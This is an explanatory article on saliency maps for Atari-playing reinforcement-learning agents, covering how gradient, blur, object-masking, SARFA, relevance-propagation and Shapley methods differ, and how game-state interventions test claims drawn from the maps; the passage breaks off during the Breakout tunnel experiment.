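# Saliency maps and measured behaviour: how to inspect a trained agent when the two disagree

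## What a saliency map of an agent shows, and what counts as a measure of its behaviour

A saliency map is a picture that scores each part of an input by how much it affects a chosen output of a neural network. In a photograph that a network labels "dog", the ears and muzzle might score high and the lawn low. Researchers first drew such maps for image classifiers, and by 2015 they were also drawing them for agents, which are trained systems that receive observations and choose actions one after another. An example is a program that plays a video game from the pixels on the screen.

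A saliency map can suggest a persuasive account of what an agent relies on and why, but an experiment on the agent's behaviour may not support it. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reports an example from an experiment on the on-screen score in the maze game Amidar.

### An agent at play

In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Every brick the ball hits vanishes and adds to the score. According to *Breakout*, a page in the Farama Foundation's documentation of the software that runs these games for researchers, the player has five lives and four possible actions at each step (do nothing, launch the ball, move left, move right). The screen is a colour image 210 pixels high and 160 wide.

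An agent that plays Breakout receives the screen image, picks an action and collects a reward, usually the change in the score since the last step. Its policy is the rule it uses to turn an observation into an action. In the work on saliency, this rule is a neural network. Some networks output a probability for each action, and the agent samples an action from those probabilities. Others output an estimate of each action's value, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.

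The agent's aim in training is a high return, the total reward it collects. Most training methods discount that total over time. In the notation of Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, the return from step *t* is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

where *R* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for Atari agents, a point that arrives 100 steps late counts for about 0.37 of a point now. When researchers report results, "return" often just means the undiscounted score of a whole episode, from the start of the game to its end.

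Three further quantities come from the return, for an agent with policy π in state *s*:

$$v^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s; \pi] \qquad q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s, a; \pi] \qquad A^\pi(s,a) = q^\pi(s,a) - v^\pi(s)$$

The state value *v* is the expected return from the current situation. The action value *q*, or Q-value, is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* now and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage *A* is *q* − *v*, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. Suppose an agent in Breakout moves left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2, and the expected returns are 30 points for left and 10 for right. The state value is then 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26, so the advantage is +4 for left and −16 for right. A situation can have a high state value and advantages close to zero, for example when the ball is far from the paddle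 and a single step either way hardly matters.

These are true expectations, which the agent is not given. Its network contains an estimate of them, and a saliency map of "the value" shows that estimate, even if it is wrong.

### Why old video games became the test bed

Breakout became established in research through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets a program play games for the Atari 2600, a console from 1977. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) wanted test problems that were varied, interesting, and made by someone other than the experimenter. The console had more than 500 games, and researchers could use the game scores as rewards without designing their own. The much-publicised success of the Deep Q-Network (DQN) followed in 2015. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes DQN as the first algorithm to reach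 human-level control in a large fraction of the games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) still called the environment the most widely used benchmark for agents that must work out objects and their relations from raw images.

The games have two more advantages for explaining an agent. First, a person can name what is on the screen (ball, paddle, enemy), so a bright patch on a map is easy to label, perhaps too easy. Second, the experimenter can alter the game. Because the emulator can save and restore a moment of play, the experimenter can carry out an intervention, which means deliberately changing one thing while holding the rest fixed to see what the change causes. The games' source code is proprietary, so Blüml's group changed them by overwriting the console's 128 bytes of memory during play. Their collection,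 HackAtari, has more than 224 variations on over 33 games, including a version of the road-crossing game Freeway in which the traffic stands still. Atrey and colleagues instead used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games with adjustable settings.

### Which output the map explains

An agent's network can have several outputs, and each has its own saliency map. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a network with two branches, one for the state value and one for the advantages, and mapped both on the racing game Enduro. In a frame with no car close ahead, the value branch had high saliency on the road, on the horizon where new cars appear, and on the score. The advantage branch showed little saliency anywhere, and the team attributed this to steering being practically irrelevant on an empty road. In another frame, with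 a car directly in front, the advantage branch responded to the car. These two frames illustrate how the branches' maps can differ, but they are weak evidence about Enduro agents in general.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made the same distinction for actor-critic agents, whose network outputs both a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the state value (the critic). They mapped saliency separately for the actor (in blue) and the critic (in red). In Breakout, the actor's saliency settled on the ball and paddle as training went on, while the critic's gathered in the upper left corner of the brick wall, where the agent digs through. Because the two outputs can depend on different parts of the screen, a saliency map is ambiguous unless its caption names the output.

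Neither map explains the outcomes of an agent's behaviour, such as the return it really gets. Beechey and colleagues distinguish these outcomes from the behaviour itself (which action the agent takes) and from predictions of the outcomes. They give the example of a self-driving car that follows road signs, each of which gives a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, though the left-hand route is exactly as long. The direction on this sign therefore influences the car's behaviour but not the outcome. The distance on the sign doesn't influence the car's behaviour, but an observer would use it to predict the length of the trip.

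An actor's saliency map concerns behaviour at a single step and a critic's map concerns a prediction, whereas the return is an outcome. If an experimenter removes something with high saliency and the return does not change, the map may still have been right about the behaviour at that step or the prediction.

### The map, the claim and the behaviour

Strong Breakout agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall and send the ball through it, so that it bounces along the top and clears bricks from above. Saliency maps of these agents can show high saliency on the tunnel. The claim that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels is an interpretation that a person adds to the map and the observed play. It introduces a concept (the tunnel) and a purpose (aiming) that the pixel scores don't contain.

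All three can come in words or in numbers:

| | Qualitative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|
| Map | A viewer's description of where the high scores lie | Average saliency inside a box around the tunnel, over many frames |
| Claim | "The agent aims at the tunnel" | "If the tunnel moves right, more shots will hit the right-hand side" |
| Behaviour | A viewer's description of how the agent plays | Return, survival time, the share of shots that reach a given column |

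A behaviour measure here is a number computed from what the agent does. The average saliency around the tunnel describes how the network responds to pixels, so it is not a behaviour measure, however many frames are averaged. People who quantify their saliency maps sometimes write as if they had measured the agent's behaviour.

The opposite mistake is to pair a claim with a real measure of behaviour that doesn't test it. Greydanus and colleagues measured their Pong agent's behaviour by its win rate, which was more than 95% against the game's built-in opponent. They also made saliency videos of three episodes of 2,000 frames each for their strong agents, and say they studied these qualitatively. As the ball approached, saliency lay on the agent's own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent exploits the fixed, predictable movements of the ball and opponent, and has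 overfitted to that one opponent. They may be right, but an agent that tracked the ball closely could also win 95% of the time. This win rate therefore doesn't distinguish such an agent from an overfitted one, though a win rate against an altered opponent might.

Return is the most common measure of behaviour, but it captures little about how an agent plays. Atrey and colleagues use reward to summarise behaviour, which is reasonable for testing whether a change harms the agent. Bellemare and colleagues found that in Tennis and Double Dunk, among other games, the best of their early agents and baselines was one that did nothing and so never lost a point. For a claim about aiming, counting where the shots go is a better measure than return.

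Fidelity, a property of the map alone, is the degree to which the map marks the inputs that drive the network's output. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) repeats a 2019 overview's distinction between fidelity and "persuasibility", which is how well an explanation satisfies its users. A tidy map with a bright patch on the ball may be persuasive but have little fidelity. Even a map with high fidelity does not show that the agent aims at tunnels in general. The tunnel may drive the action probabilities in a given frame, but the agent may respond only to a gap in the one corner where it always digs.

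### Why an agent is harder to explain than a classifier

Saliency maps are computed in much the same way for image classifiers and game-playing agents, but they leave out more about an agent. An agent's action changes what it sees next, whereas a classifier's label has no effect on the next image. If blurring a patch makes the Breakout agent slightly less likely to move left, the change may not matter, since the agent can still move left in the next frame. But the paddle may instead arrive a few pixels short and miss the ball, which changes the rest of the game. The map shows the size of the first change but not what follows from it. It also describes only one decision, while a full episode in the original Arcade Learning Environment tests could contain 3,600, because an agent acted 12 times a second for up to five minutes of play.

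Rewards also come late. In Breakout, the agent scores when the ball hits the bricks, some time after the paddle movement that sent it there. In the submarine game Seaquest, the agent has to collect a swimmer and return to the surface before its air runs out. A classifier's answer is immediately right or wrong, and one can ask which pixels led to a mistake. Most single actions in a game can't be judged this way, because whether an action is good depends on what it leads to, given the many choices the policy will make afterwards.

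Saliency maps can also miss information held in an agent's memory. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so some agents take a short stack of recent frames as input. The agents Greydanus and colleagues studied had a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next. Their maps blur only the current frame, so the blur does not change what the network has already stored about the ball. Low saliency on the ball in Pong could therefore mean that the agent ignores the ball, or that it uses information stored from earlier frames. The team acknowledged that memory matters and made preliminary attempts to visualise it.

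A high score also doesn't prove that an agent is using what is on the screen. A classifier that does well on photographs it has never seen must be using something in them, but researchers commonly train and test an Atari agent on the same game, and the games themselves contain no chance. The Farama Foundation warns in its documentation that an agent could reach top scores by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. The usual remedy is "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one. Blüml and colleagues set the chance of a repeat at 0.25. This disrupts pure memorisation but doesn't force the agent to use the objects a human player would use.

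### Saliency among other kinds of explanation

Saliency is one family of methods in explainable reinforcement learning, the field that tries to make trained agents understandable. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, selected through 2024, and sorted them first by what they explain. He counted 176 works on an agent's whole policy, 90 on single actions and only 13 on sequences of actions. He attributes this imbalance to the influence of methods for classifiers, which mostly explain either one decision or the entire model.

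Explanations of a single action mostly take one of two forms. Some describe the states or rewards that the action should bring about. Others, covered by 54 works in the survey, identify the features of the present situation that led to the choice. Saliency maps are the largest group of this second kind, with 32 works. They apply only where the agent's observation is an image, and most of the experiments used Atari games. Other explanations of this kind include scores for named features, such as a car's speed, and counterfactual states, which are altered versions of a scene in which the agent would have acted differently. To explain a whole policy, researchers have replaced the network with a readable set of rules or shown people a selection of the agent's most informative moments.

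Saulières classifies behaviour measures separately from saliency. He puts plots of rewards, action probabilities and similar metrics in a group called "inspection", among the methods that explain the policy as a whole, and he found two works of this kind. Of the 238 papers he places squarely within the field, only 55 compared their explanations with those of a different method.

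## How to compute a map, and which question each method answers

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes three main ways to compute a saliency map. Gradient methods calculate how much a tiny change to each input would change the output. Perturbation methods hide part of the input, run the network again and compare the outputs. Propagation methods work backwards through the network, dividing the output's score among the inputs. Perturbation methods work on any agent because they need only its inputs and outputs, while gradient and propagation methods need access to the network.

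Two maps of the same frame can disagree without either being faulty, because the formulas measure different things.

### Gradients

Take the screen image *s* as a list of pixel values, and let *Q(s, a)* be the network's estimate of the value of action *a*. Close to a particular image *s*₀, the network behaves roughly like a linear function. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, write this as

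$$Q(s,a) \approx w^\top s + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial s}\right|_{s_0}$$

The vector *w* has one entry per pixel, and the map shows how large each entry is. If the entry for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the Q-value by about 0.03. One forward and one backward pass through the network give all the entries, so gradient maps take little compute. The Jacobian is the full table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and papers on agents often call gradient maps Jacobian maps. The Enduro maps of Wang, Schaul and colleagues were gradient maps.

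A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose the output rises with the brightness of a pixel on the ball until the brightness reaches 0.5, and then levels off. At a brightness of 0.9 the gradient is zero, yet blacking out the pixel would change the output a lot. Greydanus and colleagues also objected that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce an image no game would show, so a bright pixel on the map may reflect a change with no physical meaning. They found the maps hard to read as well. SmoothGrad, a common remedy for the speckle in these maps, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image.

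### Blurring a patch

Greydanus and colleagues replaced the tiny change with a visible one. To score the region around pixel (*i*, *j*) of the current frame *I*, they mix the frame with a blurred copy of itself:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I) \odot M(i,j)$$

*A(I)* is the blurred copy, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask *M* has values between 0 and 1. It is highest at (*i*, *j*) and falls off as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so the frame is blurred near that point and sharp elsewhere.

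The altered frame then goes through the network, with all earlier frames left as they were. The score for the policy is half the squared change in its logits, and the score for the value is half the squared change in the value estimate:

$$S_\pi = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi_u - \pi'_u \rVert^2 \qquad S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$$

Logits (π*ᵤ* here) are the raw numbers, one per action, that the network turns into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. The team repeated the procedure at every fifth pixel across and down, so one map of the 80 × 80 frames these agents received required 16 × 16 = 256 altered frames. They then enlarged the map and laid it over the screen in colour.

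One method blurs part of the image rather than covering it with a plain grey square, because the square would add an edge and a colour that the network may respond to. Blurring the ball in Pong spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. But blurring barely changes the inside of a large, even-coloured area, so such an area can score low even if the agent depends on it.

Greydanus and colleagues computed the policy map from logits because they gave sharper maps than probabilities did. But if hiding a region adds the same number to every logit, the region can score high even though the action probabilities don't change. The score also sums over all actions, including those the agent would never take. Huber and colleagues found that scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer's learned weights.

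### Masking an object

Iyer's group wanted maps of objects, because they considered pixel maps unintelligible to most people. Their program first finds the objects by template matching: it slides a small picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where it fits. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour, giving an altered state *sₒ*, and computes

$$w_o = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

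for the chosen action *a*. This is the Q-drop, and unlike a squared change it has a sign. A positive score means that the estimate is higher with the object there, as one would expect of a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man. A negative score means that the estimate improves when the object is gone, as it might for a ghost. The cost grows with the number of objects and not with the number of pixels, so a map takes a handful of runs. An object for which nobody supplied a template gets no score at all.

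Occlusion Sensitivity, an older method from image classification, does much the same with a single-colour square patch that moves across the whole frame. Its score is 1 − *q(I′)*, where *q(I′)* is the chosen action's Q-value for the altered frame. This score differs from the Q-drop only by a constant, so both give the same map after rescaling.

Hiding one thing at a time can miss features that stand in for each other. If either of two enemies is enough to make the agent retreat, hiding one changes nothing, and both score zero. Two other methods from image classification avoid this by hiding several regions at once. RISE makes *N* random masks, each of which leaves a cell of the image visible with probability *p*, and scores a pixel λ by

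$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

A pixel gets a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME instead divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels, and blacks out different combinations of them. It then fits a simple model that predicts the network's output from which superpixels are visible, and uses the model's weights as the scores. Both methods run the network many times, and LIME's map also depends on how the user divides the image.

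### SARFA: specific and relevant features

In *Explain Your Move*, Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) argued that the blur score and the Q-drop both mark things that have nothing to do with the action. In their chess example, the engine Stockfish plays White's bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in this tactic. But removing that queen from the board worsens White's prospects whatever the move, so the state value and the Q-value of the bishop move both change, and the earlier methods mark White's queen.

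Puri's group therefore asked for two properties. Specificity means that a feature scores high only if hiding it lowers the value of the chosen action more than the values of the others. The white queen fails this test because removing it lowers the value of all moves by about the same amount. The white knight on a4 passes because removing it lowers the value of the chosen move, bishop to b6, in particular. Relevance means that a feature scores low if hiding it mainly changes the values of other actions. The black pawn on c6 should score low because removing it makes bishop to b4 more attractive but leaves the value of bishop to b6 the same.

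Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), turns each property into a number. For specificity, it applies the softmax to the Q-values and measures how far the chosen action *â* falls when the feature is hidden:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}} \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Here *s′* is the state with the feature hidden. For relevance, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and takes the softmax over the remaining ones, before and after. It compares these two distributions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

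$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{rem}(s',a)\,\ln\frac{P_{rem}(s',a)}{P_{rem}(s,a)} \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D_{KL}}$$

*K* is 1 if the other actions keep their standing relative to each other, and it approaches 0 as they are reshuffled. The score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The calculation includes only actions that are legal both before and after the change, since removing a chess piece also removes its moves. The formula makes sense as long as Δ*p* is not negative. Hiding a feature can make the chosen action look better, which makes Δ*p* negative, so an implementation needs a rule for that case, such as a score of zero.

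SARFA, the squared change and the Q-drop specify how to score a change but not how to hide a feature, so you can combine any of them with blurring, blacking out or removing a piece.

### One example, three rankings

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values (2, 1, 0) and takes the first. Hiding feature A gives (1, 0, −1), hiding B gives (0, 1, 0), and hiding C gives (2, 1, 3).

Half the squared change, taken over all three Q-values, is:

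- A: ½(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.5
- B: ½(2² + 0² + 0²) = 2
- C: ½(0² + 0² + 3²) = 4.5

The Q-drop depends only on the first action and is 2 − 1 = 1 for A, 2 − 0 = 2 for B and 2 − 2 = 0 for C.

SARFA takes more steps to compute. With everything visible, the softmax gives the first action *e*² / (*e*² + *e* + 1) ≈ 0.665. A softmax over only the other two actions gives them 0.731 and 0.269.

- Hiding A lowers every Q-value by 1, which the softmax cancels out. The first action keeps its 0.665, so Δ*p* = 0 and the score is 0.
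- Hiding B cuts the first action's share to 1 / (1 + *e* + 1) ≈ 0.212, so Δ*p* ≈ 0.453. The other two Q-values are still 1 and 0, so *D*ₖₗ = 0 and *K* = 1. The score is 2 × 0.453 / 1.453 ≈ 0.62.
- Hiding C cuts the share to *e*² / (*e*² + *e* + *e*³) ≈ 0.245, so Δ*p* ≈ 0.420. The shares of the other two actions change to 0.119 and 0.881, so *D*ₖₗ ≈ 0.829 and *K* ≈ 0.547. The score is 2 × 0.547 × 0.420 / (0.547 + 0.420) ≈ 0.48.

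| Hidden feature | Half squared change | Q-drop | SARFA | Best action with the feature hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | First |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0.62 | Second |
| C | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 | Third |

The squared change ranks C first, then B, then A. This is the right ranking for finding which feature changes the network's outputs most, regardless of which outputs change. It doesn't show whether the feature supports the chosen action. If the three numbers were logits, A would score 1.5 even though hiding it changes none of the probabilities.

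The Q-drop measures how much the estimated return for the chosen action depends on each feature, and it ranks the features B, A, C. Hiding A lowers the state value but leaves every action's advantage unchanged, so the agent still picks the first action. C scores zero, even though hiding it makes the agent pick a different action.

SARFA ranks B first, then C, then A. This order suits a user who asks what makes the agent prefer this action to the alternatives. C's score is debatable. Like the black pawn, C lowers the value of a rival action without changing the value of the chosen one, and SARFA marks it down for that. But if C were an enemy blocking the way to the right, many people would name it as the reason the agent went left. The markdown is mild here, since C still gets about three-quarters of B's score.

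That proportion depends on the units of reward. If every Q-value in the example is ten times larger, B scores about 1.00 and C about 0.17. The squared change and the Q-drop also grow, but their ratios between features stay the same.

### Passing relevance back through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output to be explained and treats its value as an amount to share out. Each neuron passes its share back to the neurons that fed it, layer by layer, until the whole amount lies on the input pixels. In the simplest version of the rule, a neuron *j* with activation *aⱼ*, connected by weight *wⱼₖ* to neuron *k* in the next layer, receives

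$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k$$

If neuron *k* has a relevance of 6, and two neurons contributed 2 and 1 to its input, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) mainly used LRP to compute the saliency that they averaged over named objects. They chose it because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and because it is faster than perturbation, which takes many runs for each input. They also repeated their key results with gradients, SmoothGrad and perturbation, which is sensible because the methods can disagree.

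An LRP score is the share of the output that a particular rule assigns to a pixel. It doesn't show what the agent would do if the pixel changed, so unlike a Q-drop, it isn't a prediction about an experiment. The user also has to choose the rule, because there are several versions for different types of layer.

### Agents with attention built in

Some agents produce a map as part of their normal operation. An attention layer gives each region of the image a weight and passes on a weighted sum, and the weights can be displayed directly as a map. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) adds a layer of this type and compares its maps with recorded human eye movements. That comparison measures resemblance to human players, who may use different information from the agent. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), the agent forms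 queries about both "what" and "where", and its scores were competitive with the best agents of the time. The maps suggested that it looked ahead along short trajectories and laid "tripwires", places where the arrival of an object triggers an action. An attention weight shows where the layer took its information from, but later layers may not use that information. *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works* (2019) used gradients of the chosen action to find out what mattered for the decision, even though its agents had attention layers.

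### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff fairly among players. Here the players are the features of the agent's observation. Imagine revealing the features one by one in a random order and noting how much the output changes when feature *i* appears. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\bigr]$$

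*F* is the set of all features, and *v(C)* is the output when only the features in *C* are visible. Beechey and colleagues define *v* separately for behaviour, predictions and outcomes. For behaviour, they average the policy over the states the agent visits that match the visible features. For outcomes, *v* is the true expected return when the agent acts on this partial information in the state being explained and acts normally everywhere else. None of the other methods above measures return. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that plays optimally always draws, so a prediction of the result doesn't depend on any square. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the outcome scores are highest on the two squares that make up the threat, because an agent that can't see them might fail to block.

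Averaging over real states avoids impossible scenes, but it also gives credit to features the policy never uses. Suppose the car that follows road signs meets only two signs, "right, 10 miles" and "left, 2 miles". With nothing visible, the probability of turning right is 0.5. At the first sign, seeing either the arrow or the distance raises it to 1, so each gets a score of 0.25, although the car steers by the arrow alone. Filling in hidden features independently of the visible ones gives the distance a score of zero, but it requires running the policy on signs that don't exist.

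The Shapley sum covers every subset of features, and 36 features have about 69 billion subsets. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) trains networks to estimate the scores. On a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation, the mean squared error fell below 0.01. Beechey and Şimşek also ran the method with 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. Training was stable, but they could not check the scores against exact values.

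Later work has changed what the scores explain. *EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) applies them to the agent's uncertainty about its return, and *ReShap* (2026) addresses policies with many features and several actions. *BXRL* (2026) proposes replacing expected return with any behaviour measure the user defines. The score would then show how much seeing a feature contributes to, for example, the share of shots that reach one side of the wall.

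### Choices left to the user

Every method requires the user to choose which output to explain. Perturbation methods also require choosing how to hide parts of the input and how large an area to hide.

| Choice | Option | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | All logits | Registers any disturbance of the policy's outputs; gave sharper maps than probabilities |
| | Q-value of the chosen action | Has a sign, so it separates helpful from harmful objects |
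| | Advantage or softmax share of the chosen action | Leaves out changes that affect all actions equally |
| | State value | Fits questions about what the agent predicts |
| Perturbation | Blur | Adds little new colour and no hard edges |
| | Black or background colour | Can remove a small object completely |
| | Removing a piece from the game | Often leaves a scene that could occur in play |
| Area | Small patches, closely spaced | Separates neighbouring objects |
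| | Large patches, widely spaced | Hides whole objects; needs fewer runs |
| | Named objects | Matches the terms in which people state their claims |

The user's question should determine which of the agent's outputs the map explains. A user who wants to know why the agent moved left needs a map of the score for that action. A map of the state value doesn't answer that question, even if it looks clear.

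Huber and colleagues concluded that a map shows only how sensitive the agent is to the particular perturbation used to make it. This held even for blur, which was meant to avoid that dependence. It therefore makes sense to choose a perturbation close to the change that the claim describes. Blur suits a claim about the ball's exact position, but a claim that the agent reacts to an enemy's presence is better tested by removing the enemy.

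A patch much smaller than the object may leave enough of it visible that the network's output barely changes, while a patch that covers both the ball and the paddle can't show which one affected the output. The spacing between patch positions determines how many altered frames the network must process. On an 80 × 80 frame, scoring every pixel takes 6,400 altered frames, and scoring every tenth pixel across and down takes 64.

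People often adjust these settings until the map looks reasonable, but Huber and colleagues warn that such a map may not match what the agent uses. They instead tried 4,918 combinations of settings across three methods and chose among them with a numerical test, allowing at most three seconds per map. A user with less computing time can at least fix the settings before looking at the frames of interest, and repeat the map with a second kind of perturbation.

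## How to turn what a map suggests into a claim that can fail, and test it

People who look at a saliency map usually want to know what strategy the agent has learned. Atrey and colleagues examined how researchers infer the strategy from the map, then tested three claims inferred this way by changing the game.

### How researchers were using maps

Atrey's group searched for papers that cited the original work on gradient, blur, object and attention maps. In a set of 90, they found 11 that used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These 11 papers made 46 claims, all about Atari games.

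| Kind of map | Claims | Claims that explain the agent's strategy | Claims with a further experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (Jacobian) | 21 | 19 | 0 |
| Blur | 11 | 9 | 1 |
| Object | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Attention | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 3 |

All 46 claims are based on the assumption that a bright area is what the agent is focusing on. Forty of them are also inferences about what the agent has learned, drawn from the map and the observed play. For example, one claim about Enduro is that the agent recognises dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains and gets ready for the next race.

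Only three claims came with further evidence. Annasamy and Sycara (2019) suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its routes, so they placed an extra pellet beside a path it had taken in training, and the agent went past without eating it. They also turned the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders upside down. The agent still shot from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) suspected that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran the agent several times and found that it died mostly from suffocation, not collisions.

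Of the 46 claims, 17 come from one paper by Yang and colleagues (2018) and eight from Greydanus's group, so the claims are not independent. A single more careful paper could have changed the proportion a good deal. Even so, nine of the 11 papers reported no further experiment for any of their claims.

Atrey's group also criticised how people worded their claims. Many were subjective. A map contains no measure of "aiming", for instance, so two viewers who disagree about it have no way to settle the question. Some claims could not be refuted at all. The group's example is the claim that a Seaquest agent "misunderstood" a diver "as an enemy", since it's unclear what observation would count against it. One could instead claim that the agent fires as often when only a diver is in front of it as when only an enemy is, which a test could show to be false.

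Viewers' expectations add to the problem. People learn a video game by sorting objects into kinds and working out what causes what, and they tend to assume the network does the same. They take a bright patch on the paddle to mean the agent has a concept of the paddle. If the ball and the tunnel are both bright, they conclude the agent is aiming the ball at the tunnel.

### A form of words that lets a claim fail

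To make such claims testable, Atrey's group proposed a template:

$$\{X\}\ \text{is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{agent has learned}\ \{R\}\ \text{resulting in}\ \{B\}$$

*X* is a set of concepts a person can identify in the image, such as bricks. *R* is a representation, something the network has learned to compute from the pixels. *B* is behaviour, defined as actions added up over a stretch of play. For Breakout, the claim becomes that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to hit the ball towards that region.

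The template separates *X*, *B* and *R*, which people often confuse. An experimenter can check *X* on a map and *B* in play, but can only infer *R*. The group's method for testing *R* relies on the network's weights staying fixed after training. They argue that if the network has learned to represent tunnels, saliency should follow the tunnel when the experimenter moves it.

That argument assumes the agent has a general representation, but an agent that responds only to gaps on the right could still aim at the tunnels it usually makes. It therefore helps to include in the template which situations the claim covers and how large an effect would count as support. For example, a test could refute "the agent aims at tunnels anywhere" without refuting "the agent aims at tunnels in the two right-hand columns".

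### Changing the game instead of the picture

At each step, the game's state (where the ball is, which bricks remain) produces an image. The network uses the image to score the actions, and the chosen action changes the state. A saliency method that blurs the ball changes only the image, so the ball is still in the game and will be sharp again in the next frame. The game never draws a half-blurred ball, so the network was not trained on such images and its output for them may mean little.

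An experimenter can change the game's state and let the game draw the new image by its own rules. The change also affects later frames, so the experimenter can let the agent play on and measure its return, survival time or path.

Atrey's group sorted interventions into three kinds:

| Kind | Pixels change | Game state changes | Concept of interest changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
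| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the input, whereas a semantics-preserving change keeps the concept under test intact. Such a change shows whether the agent's response depends on that concept or on something else, such as location. In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention alters relevant things besides the one intended. For example, if an experimenter moves the player next to an enemy to study how the agent reacts to enemies, the player also lands in another part of the maze, with other pellets and exits nearby.

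Whether an intervention is semantics-preserving depends on the claim being tested. Shifting the whole brick wall to the left preserves the concept "tunnel" but changes "tunnel on the right". The shifted wall may also never occur in ordinary play, because the original game always draws the bricks in the same columns.

The group made its changes in ToyBox, a set of rewritten versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes how an experimenter can pause a game at any point, export its state as text, edit it and resume play. Tosch, Clary and colleagues didn't have the original source code, so they checked their versions by training agents in both the originals and the rewrites. They ran three training algorithms ten times each and found similar scores and rankings for Breakout and Amidar. According to *ToyBox* (2018), an earlier description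 of the software, they considered tests that edit a game's state impossible at the time in the standard Atari environment, which supplies the state only as an image or as 1,024 bits of memory. Blüml's group later got round this limit with HackAtari.

Editing the state requires knowing the rules that govern it. The enemies in Amidar seem to move in fixed loops, probably stored as a list of positions. If an experimenter moves an enemy towards the player, one step later it jumps to the next position on its list. Tosch's group therefore added enemies that follow other rules, such as turning at random or chasing the player.

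### The tunnel in Breakout

Atrey's three tests used agents trained for 40 million iterations with A2C, a common actor-critic method. The group formed its hypotheses by watching episodes with the maps overlaid and noting behaviour that was unusual, interesting or popular in the literature. It made gradient, blur and object maps for every test.

To test the tunnel claim, the researchers took a frame in which the tunnel was highly salient and shifted the bricks sideways by different distances. If the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the saliency should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, the researchers also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks, and mirroring the scene. The pattern around the tunnel still changed.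 They concluded that saliency on the tunnel depends heavily on where the tunnel is, so saliency that appears just after a tunnel forms doesn't show that the tunnel caused it.

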